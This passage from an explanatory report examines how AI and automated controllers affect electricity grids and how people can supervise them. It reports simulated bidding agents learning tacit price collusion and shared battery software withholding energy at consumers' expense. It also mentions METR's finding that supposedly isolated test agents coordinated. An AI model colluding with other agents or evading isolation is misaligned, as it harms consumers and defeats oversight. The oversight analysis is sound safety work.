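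Buying from more makers would reduce the damage any one of them could do, but not by enough. Europe had about 269 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2023. Keeping every maker's share below 3 GW would take about 90 makers of equal size. If only half the capacity were online and panels were producing half their maximum, it would still take more than 20, each with a cloud service to secure. Some would probably respond to security reports as slowly as Growatt did.

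Limits inside each device are a better first defence than a ban on particular suppliers, because they protect against a hostile government, a thief with a stolen password and an honest manufacturer's mistake.

Makers can still send repairs centrally if they install them in stages. If SMA sent an update to 1% of the systems on its portal first, a serious error would affect about 400 MW worldwide, which most large grids could absorb. The other 99% would keep the old flaw for longer, though, so a maker has to move faster when attackers are already exploiting it.

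## What happens when many independent controllers share one grid?

Controllers can disturb a grid together even without a shared clock, an identical threshold or a remote command. Each one changes the voltage or price that the others measure, so each partly reacts to the others' reactions. This can cause problems with just four inverters, even when each one works properly.

### Three inverters settle and four don't

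Suppose strong sunshine pushes the voltage at one point on a street 10 volts above its target. Every inverter there measures the excess and absorbs reactive power in proportion to it, which lowers the voltage. They all act at the same moment, then measure again and adjust. One inverter's correction lowers the voltage by 0.3 volts for each volt of excess, a figure engineers call the loop gain.

With $N$ inverters of gain $g$, and an excess of $d$ volts before any correction, the excess after each step is

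$$v_{t+1} = d - Ng\,v_t$$

| Step | One inverter | Three inverters | Four inverters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 V | 10 V | 10 V |
| 1 | 7.0 V | 1.0 V | −2.0 V |
| 2 | 7.9 V | 9.1 V | 12.4 V |
| 3 | 7.6 V | 1.8 V | −4.9 V |
| 4 | 7.7 V | 8.4 V | 15.9 V |
| 5 | 7.7 V | 2.5 V | −9.0 V |
| Eventually | 7.7 V | 5.3 V | Never settles |

The proof takes two lines. If the voltage settles, it settles at the value $v^*$ that the formula leaves unchanged, which is $d/(1+Ng)$. Subtracting that value from both sides gives

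$$v_{t+1} - v^* = -Ng\,(v_t - v^*)$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the settled value by $Ng$ and reverses its direction. The distance shrinks only if $Ng$ is below 1. Three inverters have a combined gain of 0.9, so they settle, but they take about 22 steps to cut the distance by 90%. Four have a combined gain of 1.2, so each swing is larger than the last. On a real street the swings would stop growing once the inverters reached the most reactive power they can supply or absorb, but the voltage would keep swinging.

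An engineer who tested the fourth inverter alone would find nothing wrong with it, because it is identical to the other three.

On a real network, inverters connect at different points and affect each other by different amounts. *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2015) gives a stability condition for a whole network, which reduces to the rule above when identical inverters connect at one point. Instability becomes more likely as the network grows or its main line gets longer. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) adds that inverters near the far end of long rural lines need the most cautious settings, so giving every inverter the same setting is risky.

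### Smaller steps and weaker corrections

One remedy is for each inverter to move only part of the way towards its new setting. If it moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, each step multiplies the distance from the settled value by

$$1 - \alpha(1 + Ng)$$

With half steps, the four inverters that could not settle before remove nine tenths of the remaining distance at each step. Half steps work for up to nine of these inverters, but with ten the multiplier is −1 and the voltage swings forever. Smaller steps therefore raise the limit on the number of inverters but do not remove it. Inverters under the 2018 US standard usually adjust over a few seconds instead of jumping, which should help in the same way.

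Four inverters also settle if each uses a weaker correction, with a gain of 0.2 and a combined gain of 0.8, but they leave the voltage 5.6 volts too high. With half steps at the original gain, they would leave it 4.5 volts too high.

Choosing the settings for the whole network at once avoids some of this compromise. *Network-Cognizant Voltage Droop Control for Distribution Grids* (2017) describes a method that recalculates the settings of 21 simulated inverters every 15 minutes. In the same simulation, settings from the IEEE 1547 guidelines of the time let the voltage rise more than 5% above normal, past the upper limit. The distribution company would need a good model of its network and a link to every inverter, which would bring the security risks of any remote channel.

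*Lyapunov Stability of Smart Inverters Using Linearized DistFlow Approximation* (2020) proposes a method in which each inverter adjusts its own response when the voltage starts to oscillate, using only local information and no central computer. The method worked in simulations of passing clouds and cyberattacks. Manufacturers could build it into new inverters, and owners of older ones could add a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi. Whether it works on a real street depends on how well the street fits the method's assumptions.

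Inverters could also learn to adjust for each other's actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several controllers train together on a simulated network, for example with a reward for keeping every voltage within limits. The training software can use measurements from the whole network, while each finished controller uses only its own. But the network changes after training. Three inverters that learned a gain of 0.3 would do well in training but start to swing when a neighbour installed a fourth. Few learned controllers have been used outside simulations and test benches, so there is little evidence of how they perform when others are added nearby.

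### RAND's game of generators and aggregators

The inverters in the example all follow one fixed rule. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) instead modelled companies that choose their own actions, and studied what happens as more of them use AI. Their RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, has not been peer reviewed.

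In the model, generators choose how much power to produce and aggregators choose how much to consume. Generators pay for fuel, aggregators benefit from consumption, and everyone pays a penalty when supply and demand don't match. The score for the whole grid, which the paper calls social welfare, is

$$\Phi = \text{benefits} - \text{costs} - \lambda\,\lvert\text{demand} + \text{losses} - \text{supply}\rvert$$

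where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

At each step the model picks one player at random. Unless a network fault has cut that player off, it chooses a new action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the payoff from an action and $T$ controls how reliably the player picks the best one. If two actions are worth 5 and 3, a player with a $T$ of 1 picks the worse one 12% of the time. With a $T$ of 3, it does so 0.25% of the time.

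Tapia and colleagues tested four advantages that AI players might have over other players, one at a time. In one test, an AI player could choose any action, while other players could choose only actions close to their current one. In the others, it could act more often, lose its connection half as often, or pick the best action more reliably. They tried 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI players of each type, and six of one type alone. They ran each combination 50 times for 1,000 steps.

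Problems arose only with the wider range of actions. With one AI player of each type, welfare rose slowly towards its maximum, near zero on the model's scale. With three of each, it rose faster and stayed fairly steady. With more than three, it rose faster still, but more of the runs then fell to around −4.5 million and stayed there.

This happens because every player occasionally makes a bad choice. A player limited to nearby actions can only make a small mistake, which the next player can usually correct. A player with the whole range may jump from very low output to very high, and the players who act next may be unable to compensate or may make mistakes of their own. The cautious players therefore act as a buffer, which weakens as AI players replace them.

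When Tapia and colleagues limited AI players to nearby actions too, the falls disappeared. But welfare settled at about −970,000, compared with an average of about −16,000 for runs with three unrestricted AI players of each type. The limit prevented the worst outcome but also removed much of the benefit. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a wider but still limited range of actions might do better.

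This is best treated as a hypothesis. The base model comes from an earlier study whose results Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce. They found the same low, stable level, but also a higher one near zero that the earlier study had not reported. They suggest that self-interested players may naturally end up at the low level. If so, some of the runs that looked stable might also have fallen had they continued past 1,000 steps.

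The paper is also inconsistent about the number of AI players at which instability begins. One passage describes six of each type as fairly stable but cites the graph for three, and elsewhere the paper lists the graph for six among the unstable cases.

The AI in the model sees every option but makes random mistakes as often as the other players. A company would buy software that also chooses better among its options, and the main results don't show what many such players would do together. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and spreading failures. The role of the buffer does seem likely to carry over to real grids, because limiting how far a controller can move in one step also limits the damage from a bad decision.

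### Homes that bid for power

A market can coordinate independent devices if each one submits a bid before the price is set. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested this in the GridWise Olympic Peninsula Project, which ran in Washington and Oregon from early 2006 to March 2007. PNNL's *GridWise Olympic Peninsula Demonstration* calls the project the first retail market of its kind, with a new price every five minutes.

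An invented example shows how such an auction works. A local line can carry 750 kW, and equipment that ignores prices is using 700 kW. That leaves 50 kW for 15 water heaters of 5 kW each, whose bids range from 1 to 15 cents per kWh. The ten highest bids are accepted, the price is set between 5 and 6 cents, and the other five heaters wait. Five minutes later, the water in those five is cooler and they bid more. The chargers in the earlier two-slot example kept swinging between slots because they followed the previous night's price. Here the price reflects current demand, so the heaters can't all switch on in the same cheap period.

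*Pacific Northwest GridWise Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) describes the real trial, which divided 112 homes evenly between fixed prices, time-of-use prices, five-minute prices and a control group. Owners picked a comfort setting from a list to determine how strongly their thermostats and water heaters responded to price, and they could override the system. Five municipal water pumps also bid. Diesel generators bid to take commercial buildings off the grid at a price that covered the generators' running costs.

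The market kept imports within the limit in all but one five-minute interval of the year. Hammerstrom and colleagues estimate that the market reduced peak demand by 5% with a 750 kW limit and by 20% with a 500 kW limit.

Homes with five-minute prices also moved some of their heating and cooling to the very early morning, although their thermostats could not predict prices. While the 500 kW limit applied, these homes used an average of 14.2 kWh a day for heating and cooling, compared with a baseline of 12.2 kWh, and the peak of their average load rose from 0.8 to 0.9 kW. The market eased the load on the line without necessarily reducing each home's consumption.

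This is good evidence that simple devices can share a limit through an auction, but the trial's conditions were much easier than those on a real street. The equipment was in several places, and the project's computers added it up as if one line served it all. Participants spent money from accounts the project had funded and kept whatever was left. The homes contributed only about 75 kW of controllable load, while the pumps could draw about 150 kW and the generators supplied up to about 350 kW when needed. Earlier theory suggests that a market is less stable when all demand responds to the price, and this trial was far from that condition.

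The devices also depended on a central computer to set the price. Their connections were sometimes unreliable, but Hammerstrom and colleagues report that the equipment almost always worked well in its default mode until the connection returned. A price updated every five minutes couldn't have damped the voltage swings in the inverter example, which can build up much faster.

AEP Ohio took part in another trial with the same kind of auction in 2013. A later, larger project in the Northwest used a different design that also accounted for how the grid would respond in future, according to Greentech Media's *Results From the World's Biggest Transactive Energy Test*.

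### Can bidding programs learn to keep prices high?

The water heaters weren't programmed to misstate what electricity was worth to them, and may have had nothing to gain by it. Companies that sell power have more to gain. If a few of them each use a program that learns from its profits, the programs might learn to keep prices high, since all the companies earn more when none undercuts the others. Economists call this tacit collusion because prices rise without any agreement between the companies.

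High prices last only if undercutting doesn't pay. Suppose each seller earns €10 a round while prices stay high, and one could earn €15 in a single round by undercutting the others. If the others respond with low bids that cut its profit to €6 a round for the next three rounds, it gains €5 and then loses €12, compared with keeping prices high.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for this pattern in simulated markets. Four generators supplied a network with seven nodes. After each round, each generator's program received its own output and profit and the price at every node, but not the other generators' bids. The program could change one number, which set how steeply the generator's asking price rose with output. The researchers created 18 markets by varying demand, the differences in the generators' costs, and whether lines had limits.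 The programs trained for 100,000 rounds in each market.

Prices ended up only modestly above the competitive level in markets without line limits, and much further above it in markets with them. The difference alone doesn't prove collusion, because a generator behind a full line can charge more when nobody else can reach its customers, whether or not it expects retaliation.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore picked three suspicious markets and tested each in three ways:

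- They forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit. In two markets, competitors lowered their bids, reduced its profit, and later returned to their old bids.
- They retrained the programs with almost no memory or concern for future profit. Bids often stayed high, but in those two markets the retaliation disappeared.
- They let the generators take turns making the most profitable immediate bid. In the same two markets this paid at first, and then left the generators generally worse off than before.

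The third market failed all three tests, so its high prices probably came from the line limits alone. The two markets that passed had low demand. Their generators had more than twice the capacity customers needed and still learned to keep prices up, though the line limits also caused part of the increase.

Two cases out of 18 don't give a rate, because the researchers tested only the three they had selected. Demand and costs also stayed fixed, which made the other generators' behaviour much easier to learn than it would be in a real market. A more serious limitation is that, during training, the part of the software that judged each bid could use joint information about the market, which rival companies would not normally share. The experiment shows that learned bids can support high prices without the finished programs exchanging messages, but it doesn't show that separately trained programs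 would learn to do the same.

### Rival batteries with the same software

Evidence from Australia points to a different problem, which is that many competing battery owners use the same companies' software to bid in the electricity market. Eschenbaum (2026), in the working paper *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied 52 large batteries in this market, which runs every five minutes, from April 2025 to February 2026. Eschenbaum could link 42 of them to a software provider. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran 24 of those 42, with about two thirds of their combined capacity.

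Batteries with the same software tended to revise their bids at the same times. In July 2025, Australia's market operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held. After that, the correlation in revision times between same-software batteries in a region rose from 0.22 to 0.35, while it stayed near 0.04 for batteries with different software. The new information also made the market more efficient by helping batteries save energy for the hours when the grid needed it most.

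Similar bids aren't necessarily anticompetitive, since two programs with the same forecast will often reach the same answer. Eschenbaum therefore looked for batteries that held back energy when their owners would have profited from selling it. For each case, the study recalculated the market with a little more energy on offer at the current price, then asked what weight $\lambda$ on rivals' profits would explain the decision not to sell:

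$$\Delta\Pi_{\text{owner}} + \lambda\,\Delta\Pi_{\text{rivals}} \leq 0$$

Here $\Delta\Pi$ is the change in profit, and the rivals are batteries with the same software but different owners. Suppose selling more would earn the owner A$20, net of what the energy would be worth later, and lower the regional price by A$1.28 per MWh, the median effect in the study. Rivals selling 20 MWh in those five minutes would then lose A$25.60. An owner who cares only about their own battery has a $\lambda$ of 0 and sells. Holding back makes sense only if $\lambda$ is at least 0.78.

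In the evening peak, Eschenbaum's estimates of $\lambda$ were at or above 0.75, and mostly 1, when one provider's software ran about 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced close to the market price. There was no sign of the effect below 30%, and above 70% there were too few cases with more than one owner to tell. The estimated cost to consumers was about A$5.5 million a year.

Any battery that sells more lowers the price for everyone, so the effect might not depend on shared software. To test this, Eschenbaum drew 500 comparison groups of batteries with similar capacity but different software. None explained the decisions as well as the group that shared software. Hindsight is also unlikely to explain the effect, which was strongest in bids revised within 15 minutes of the sale, when forecasts are accurate.

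Hidden costs, such as battery wear or private contracts, are harder to rule out. Eschenbaum compares the cost needed to explain each result with a benchmark of about A$11 per MWh. Eschenbaum concludes that the required cost is above this benchmark in every group of results, but for Fluence at shares of 30% to 40% it is only A$8. That is the weakest result, and most of the others need much larger costs.

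The bids also can't show why the software behaves this way. It might treat all its customers' batteries as one fleet when it predicts how a sale will affect the price, without anyone having intended that. Owners may not notice, because the calculations are complex and owners rarely change the bids.

This is stronger evidence of harm than the simulation, though it concerns shared software rather than programs that learned to cooperate. The amount is small for a national market, but batteries make up 46% of a record 64 GW of projects waiting to connect to the Australian grid. Anyone assessing competition there should consider which software runs the batteries as well as who owns them.

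### Agents that can send messages

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that test agents meant to be isolated from each other had coordinated. Those agents were language models that could write to each other and choose their own steps, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to grid controllers. An inverter can affect its neighbours only through voltage, and a bidding program its rivals only through the market. The language-model agents in control rooms more closely resemble those METR studied, and some share information by design, but they have no authority over equipment.

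## Can people still supervise these systems?

Vendors and utilities say there is a "human in the loop" when a person decides whether to follow a control-room agent's advice. This protects the grid only if the person can notice a problem, understand it and act in time.

### How long a person needs

A person can supervise a single action only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

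where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time between the first sign of trouble and damage that nobody can reverse. When lightning struck the British line in August 2019, relays opened it in 0.07 seconds. ESO began calling on short-term reserve after about 27 seconds, nearly 400 times as long, and its alarms were working.

The number of decisions matters as well as the speed of each one. If $\lambda$ decisions arrive every minute and each takes $t$ minutes, the control room needs at least $\lambda t$ people doing nothing else. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a slide deck by Kroposki from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, gives 1,000 alarms an hour as an example of the alarm floods that operators face. At a minute each, those alarms would occupy 17 people. NASPI (2021), a North American group that works on grid measurement, puts control-room staffing at three to five dispatchers per shift.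 Even if five dispatchers did nothing else, they would have only 18 seconds for each alarm.

### Four forms of supervision

People can set limits before a controller acts, approve each action, watch it run and stop it if necessary, or audit its actions afterwards. The right combination depends on the controller.

| Controller | Limits set in advance | Approval of each action | Watching, with power to stop | Audit afterwards |
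|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | The main safeguard | Impossible | Impossible during a fault | Fault recordings show whether it tripped correctly |
| Battery fleet | The main safeguard: a minimum reserve and a maximum rate of change | Practical only for the day's plan | Works if the fleet changes slowly | Staff compare commands with meter readings |
| Control-room assistant | No tools that operate equipment | The main safeguard | Helps staff notice old or missing data | Staff compare advice, decisions and results |
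| Home assistant | No tools for the most dangerous actions | Suits doors, alarms and new automations | Works when somebody is home and awake | An activity log shows what ran overnight |

People cannot approve each action taken by a large battery fleet. If software revised the schedules of 110,000 batteries every five minutes, it would send about 32 million commands a day. An employee can instead approve the day's plan and the limits around it.

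Limiting how fast output can change can also make human supervision more useful. Suppose a 425 MW fleet can change its output by at most 10% of its capacity per minute, and an employee needs three minutes to notice and stop a faulty command. The command would change output by about 130 MW in that time. Without the limit, it could change output by the full 425 MW before the employee noticed. Stopping the command also has to be gradual.

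Human approval suits a control-room assistant better. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a research system that its developers first trained to control a grid by itself, then put under an operator's control. The software monitors the grid for overloads and line failures and recommends actions in under three seconds. The operator reviews them and confirms one, which the software then applies. Fast recommendations leave the operator more time for this review but don't make the review faster.

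The way an assistant asks for approval also matters. Kroposki's slides include a mock-up in which an assistant asks three yes-or-no questions: whether to restart a data link, whether to repeat a power-flow calculation, and whether to change the output of generators. Repeating a calculation is harmless, but changing generator output affects the real grid, and an operator who has just typed "Y" twice for routine steps could easily type it a third time.

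TenneT, which runs high-voltage networks in the Netherlands and Germany, has a decision-support tool called GridOptions in its control room. According to *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, tools like this still offer only one-way assistance. A better assistant would let the operator question and refine its advice.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, lost its alarm software nearly two hours before a blackout spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario. The official investigation, U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), gives the sequence in Eastern Daylight Time:

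| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software stalls shortly afterwards |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, calls about a line that tripped and switched back in; FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 14:41 | The main server running the alarm software fails |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | A 345 kV line touches a tree and trips |
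| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it, but the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 | A second 345 kV line trips after touching a tree |
| 15:41 | A third trips the same way |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line trips, which starts the wider cascade |

The software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed, the program moved to the backup server, still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff received automatic messages about the server failures but didn't tell the operators, or ask them after the restart whether the alarms were working.

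Most of FirstEnergy's control system still collected accurate data and sent it to neighbouring companies. The operators could have found the tripped lines by searching screen by screen, but they saw no reason to. At 15:19, AEP called again to say that a relay had confirmed the earlier trip. FirstEnergy's operator was still relying on the failed alarm system and replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem.

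MISO, the area's reliability coordinator, was supposed to provide backup from a second control room. It had software that could predict which line failures would cause overloads. An analyst turned off the software's automatic schedule to correct an error and forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch. That lapse and a later data problem kept the software effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04.

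Supervision failed here because FirstEnergy's operators noticed the problem late, not because they had too little time. An hour passed between the first of the three line trips and the loss of the Sammis-Star line, and reliability rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to make the grid secure again. But its operators became aware of the lost lines only at about 15:45, about 40 minutes into that hour.

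FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to disconnect customers and never used it. The Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have averted the 2003 blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand at 3 p.m. Even a well-informed operator would have had trouble doing this quickly, because the company had few switches for disconnecting customers remotely.

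According to NERC's report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, FirstEnergy had no regular check on whether its alarm software was running. A cheap, separate device could have sent a test alarm every minute and sounded a buzzer if the test didn't come through. Operators would then have known within a minute or two, much sooner than they did, that a lack of alarms no longer meant the grid was healthy.

### Bainbridge's argument

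The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the people left to supervise automatic systems often do it badly. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to program and leave the rest to people, including unusual cases the designers could not foresee. The supervisors also have to watch equipment that rarely fails, and people struggle to pay attention for long when nothing happens.

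The people supervising the system lose practice. Suppose an operator resolves 50 overloads a year, about one a week, and software then takes over the 48 easiest. The operator is left with the two hardest, six months apart. When one comes, the operator also has to work out what the software has been doing, which someone running the grid by hand would already know.

Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to check a computer's decisions. If companies use the computer because it can consider more information in less time than a person can, the person checking it can't repeat its work before the decision is due and can only judge whether the answer looks reasonable.

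She concluded that a very reliable automatic system may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least experience. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job, which prepared them for ordinary days. According to the Task Force, they had no simulator training for emergencies and had never experienced a major disturbance. They were NERC-certified, but the certification offered little insight into emergencies.

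This is a reason to give operators simulator practice and regular turns at manual control. It isn't a reason to avoid automation, which, when it works, usually reduces an operator's workload and improves the result. But if a utility takes the saved staff time as profit, its operators lose the time they needed for practice.

### Do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias occurs when someone accepts a computer's wrong advice over better evidence or judgment. The clearest measurements of this bias come from outside the power industry, so they can only suggest what a grid operator would do.

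*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's view 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the assessments, but a larger share of those in which the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make the experts give in more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

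*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of cases (143) in one group and 3.9% (20) in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. A control room operator who makes that error can let a line overload by dismissing a sound warning, as FirstEnergy's operators dismissed AEP's.

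Automation bias probably depends on how much people care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of those nine studies paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence or none. This is reassuring, because grid operators are experts with a strong interest in the result. But none of these findings covers people who have already approved many sound recommendations in the same month.

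Real control rooms could supply better evidence, but the figures companies publish rarely show whether people can still supervise these systems. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), a promotional case study from the European electricity industry association, describes an agent that runs a utility's analysis tools and advises its operators. The operators accept 70–85% of the recommendations and make decisions in 40–65% less time.

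The rate at which operators accept a system's recommendations does not show whether they catch its errors. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and operators accept 80%, the 200 they reject could include all 20 wrong ones or none of them. Faster decisions are also ambiguous, because operators may have saved time on gathering data or on thinking. A utility could test its operators by mixing known errors into recommendations during simulator training and counting how many they catch.

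### Four tests for a human in the loop

A person in the loop needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the system they are checking, the authority to refuse, and a workable alternative.

| Supervisor | Time | Independent information | Authority | Workable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's operators, 15:05 to 16:05 | An hour | Available by telephone, but dismissed | Yes | Slow, with few remote switches |
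| Engineer reviewing advice on tomorrow's maintenance | Minutes to hours | Yes, if they can run the study themselves | Yes | Postpone the work |
| Aggregator employee watching a battery fleet | Depends on the fleet's rate limit | Only if they have meter readings as well as the software's own display | Yes | Return batteries gradually to stored schedules |
| Household with a home assistant, at night | None while asleep | The room itself, once awake | Yes | Wall switches and the device's own controls |

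Planned maintenance is the easiest task for people to supervise, which supports the California ISO's choice to start with outage requests. Of the things supervision requires, independent information is the easiest to lose. In Ontario, an employee who checked the thermostat contractor's savings estimates against the contractor's own data, instead of electricity meter readings, would have found nothing wrong.

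The need for a workable alternative is easy to overlook because the operator can always press "reject". If an assistant presents only one plan with two minutes left to decide, rejecting it leaves the operator with no plan, so most people would approve it. The assistant should therefore present at least two plans that a conventional solver has checked, along with what will happen if the operator does nothing.

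### What utilities can reconstruct afterwards

Audit is the only form of supervision that doesn't need a person who can react quickly, but it does need records. An unnamed expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". That is one person's judgment, not a survey result, but the difficulty is real. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains that AI behaviour is hard to reproduce because models can give different answers to the same input, and because it also depends on data, configurations and policies that change.

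An auditor therefore can't simply run the software again. The utility has to save the data the system read, the model version and settings, each tool call and its result, the advice, and the name of whoever approved it. Clocks also have to agree, as investigators of the Spanish blackout found. These records show what the system read and did, but only partly show why. A language model can write an explanation of its decision, but it writes that text the same way as any other, and the explanation may not describe what produced the decision.

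Actions that software decides not to take are easy to leave out of the record. An article in Utility Dive gives the example of security software that flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool that passes on 500 of them. If the tool doesn't record why it dismissed the other 9,500, nobody can check whether it missed an attack. With records, an auditor could check a random sample of 300 dismissed events. If all 300 were harmless, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 1% of the dismissals were wrong, though that could still mean up to 95 wrongly dismissed events a day.

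State regulators in the US have begun asking utilities for this kind of information. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), Arizona was the only state with a formal examination under way as of August 2026. EEPower's *Arizona's AI docket previews what utilities will need to prove* says the real test is what a utility can show about how its systems behave, how it logs them and who is accountable.

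New York followed on 17 September with an order giving electric, gas and water utilities 60 days, until about 16 November 2026, to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures (Utility Dive, *AI in the Power Sector*). The state's Public Service Commission will then compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. Utilities will have to report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The exercise starts with a request for information and has produced no findings on how well utilities supervise their software, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

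The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set, a definition broad enough to include a battery optimiser as well as a language model. Regulators and companies have so far mentioned mostly advisory uses, such as predicting outages, inspecting equipment and finding overgrown trees in drone pictures. The Commission's worries include invented information, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Its chairman, Rory Christian, accepts that some uses may benefit customers overall.

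An inventory is a sensible start, because a regulator can't supervise software it doesn't know about. But a utility could truthfully write "an operator approves every action" beside a system whose operator has eighteen seconds to decide and no second source of data. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have asked their state's regulator to go slightly further and require details of the human oversight of each system. Those details would be more useful if utilities had to state how long the operator has to decide, what other information they can see, and how often they have caught errors planted as a test.

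### When approval makes the grid less safe

Some engineers think that adding human approval can make the grid more dangerous. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and Becejac (2023) looked for tasks that utilities could automate to make normal and emergency operation safer. They observed that control-room staff have traditionally hesitated to accept such changes. Kroposki recommends automation "especially in emergency condition", when alarms arrive fastest and operators most need help.

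The 2003 blackout supports them. Some other parts of North America had schemes that automatically disconnected customers when voltage fell too far, but northern Ohio had few automatic protections. Relays at substations could have measured the falling voltage without relying on FirstEnergy's frozen alarms. The Task Force's estimate of 1,500 MW applied to both automatic and manual disconnection. A scheme that needed an operator's approval would have had to wait for someone who thought the grid was fine.

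But an automatic device also started the wider cascade. The relay on the Sammis-Star line measured low voltage and very high current and tripped as if there were a short circuit, although the line was only heavily overloaded. An operator could not have vetoed the trip in time. Engineers could have prevented it only by choosing a relay setting beforehand that distinguished an overload from a fault.

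When actions have to happen within seconds, people should approve the rules rather than each action. They should still approve individual actions when there is time to check and a person may know something the software can't measure, such as that a crew is working near a line. A home assistant's request to unlock a door meets both conditions, and so does a plan to take a power line out of service tomorrow.

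Supervising through rules takes more work than it may seem, because someone has to test the rules in conditions that rarely occur. The rollout in Eurelectric's case study takes about 12 months and includes shadow operation, in which the software runs alongside staff without controlling anything, followed by a pilot with operators. This is a good way to find ordinary mistakes, but a year may pass without a serious emergency, so engineers also have to simulate failed sensors, old data and several faults at once.

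Each limit also needs a named reviewer and a date for its next review, or it can become dangerous as the grid changes, the way Germany's 50.2 Hz rule did.

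## What do laws and standards require?

Most rules for the grid apply to one plant, one product or one company. A power station has to meet reliability standards and a thermostat has to be safe before it can be sold, but a fleet of 100,000 thermostats is neither a power station nor a single product. Of the binding laws discussed here, only the EU AI Act deals specifically with AI, and its main duties for electricity start in December 2027.

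### When grid software is high-risk in Europe

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways for a system to qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU laws require an independent body to assess. Or it can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as serving as a safety component in the supply of electricity.

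The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the old definition could have made too many systems high-risk.

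The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are narrower, requiring a safety component to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, for example by detecting abnormal behaviour or triggering a safe stop. Software used solely for cybersecurity doesn't count, and regulators should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Software is high-risk only if the government has also formally identified the company using it as critical. That company doesn't have to tell its supplier about this status, so a developer may not know whether a sale makes its product high-risk.

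The Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the EU adopted the Omnibus. Commission guidelines don't bind courts, so courts could read the new wording about dangerous failures to cover systems that the draft leaves out.

Relays and inverters that only follow rules written by engineers are not AI systems under the Act. The Act would therefore not have applied to most of the equipment that disconnected in Spain in 2025. That equipment had to follow grid codes, including ride-through rules.

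### Testing the definition on three systems

The European Commission's examples make it hard to classify an AI system that advises control-room operators. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists as high-risk an AI system that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as grid stability. But the Commission's online examples treat a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage as not high-risk, because the system is one precaution among several and the operator decides what to do.

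A European version of California's outage-review software would probably fall outside the high-risk class too. An agent that recommends moving 50 MW of generation to prevent an overload is closer to the boundary. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system's class depends on its intended purpose, so human approval doesn't by itself determine whether the agent is high-risk.

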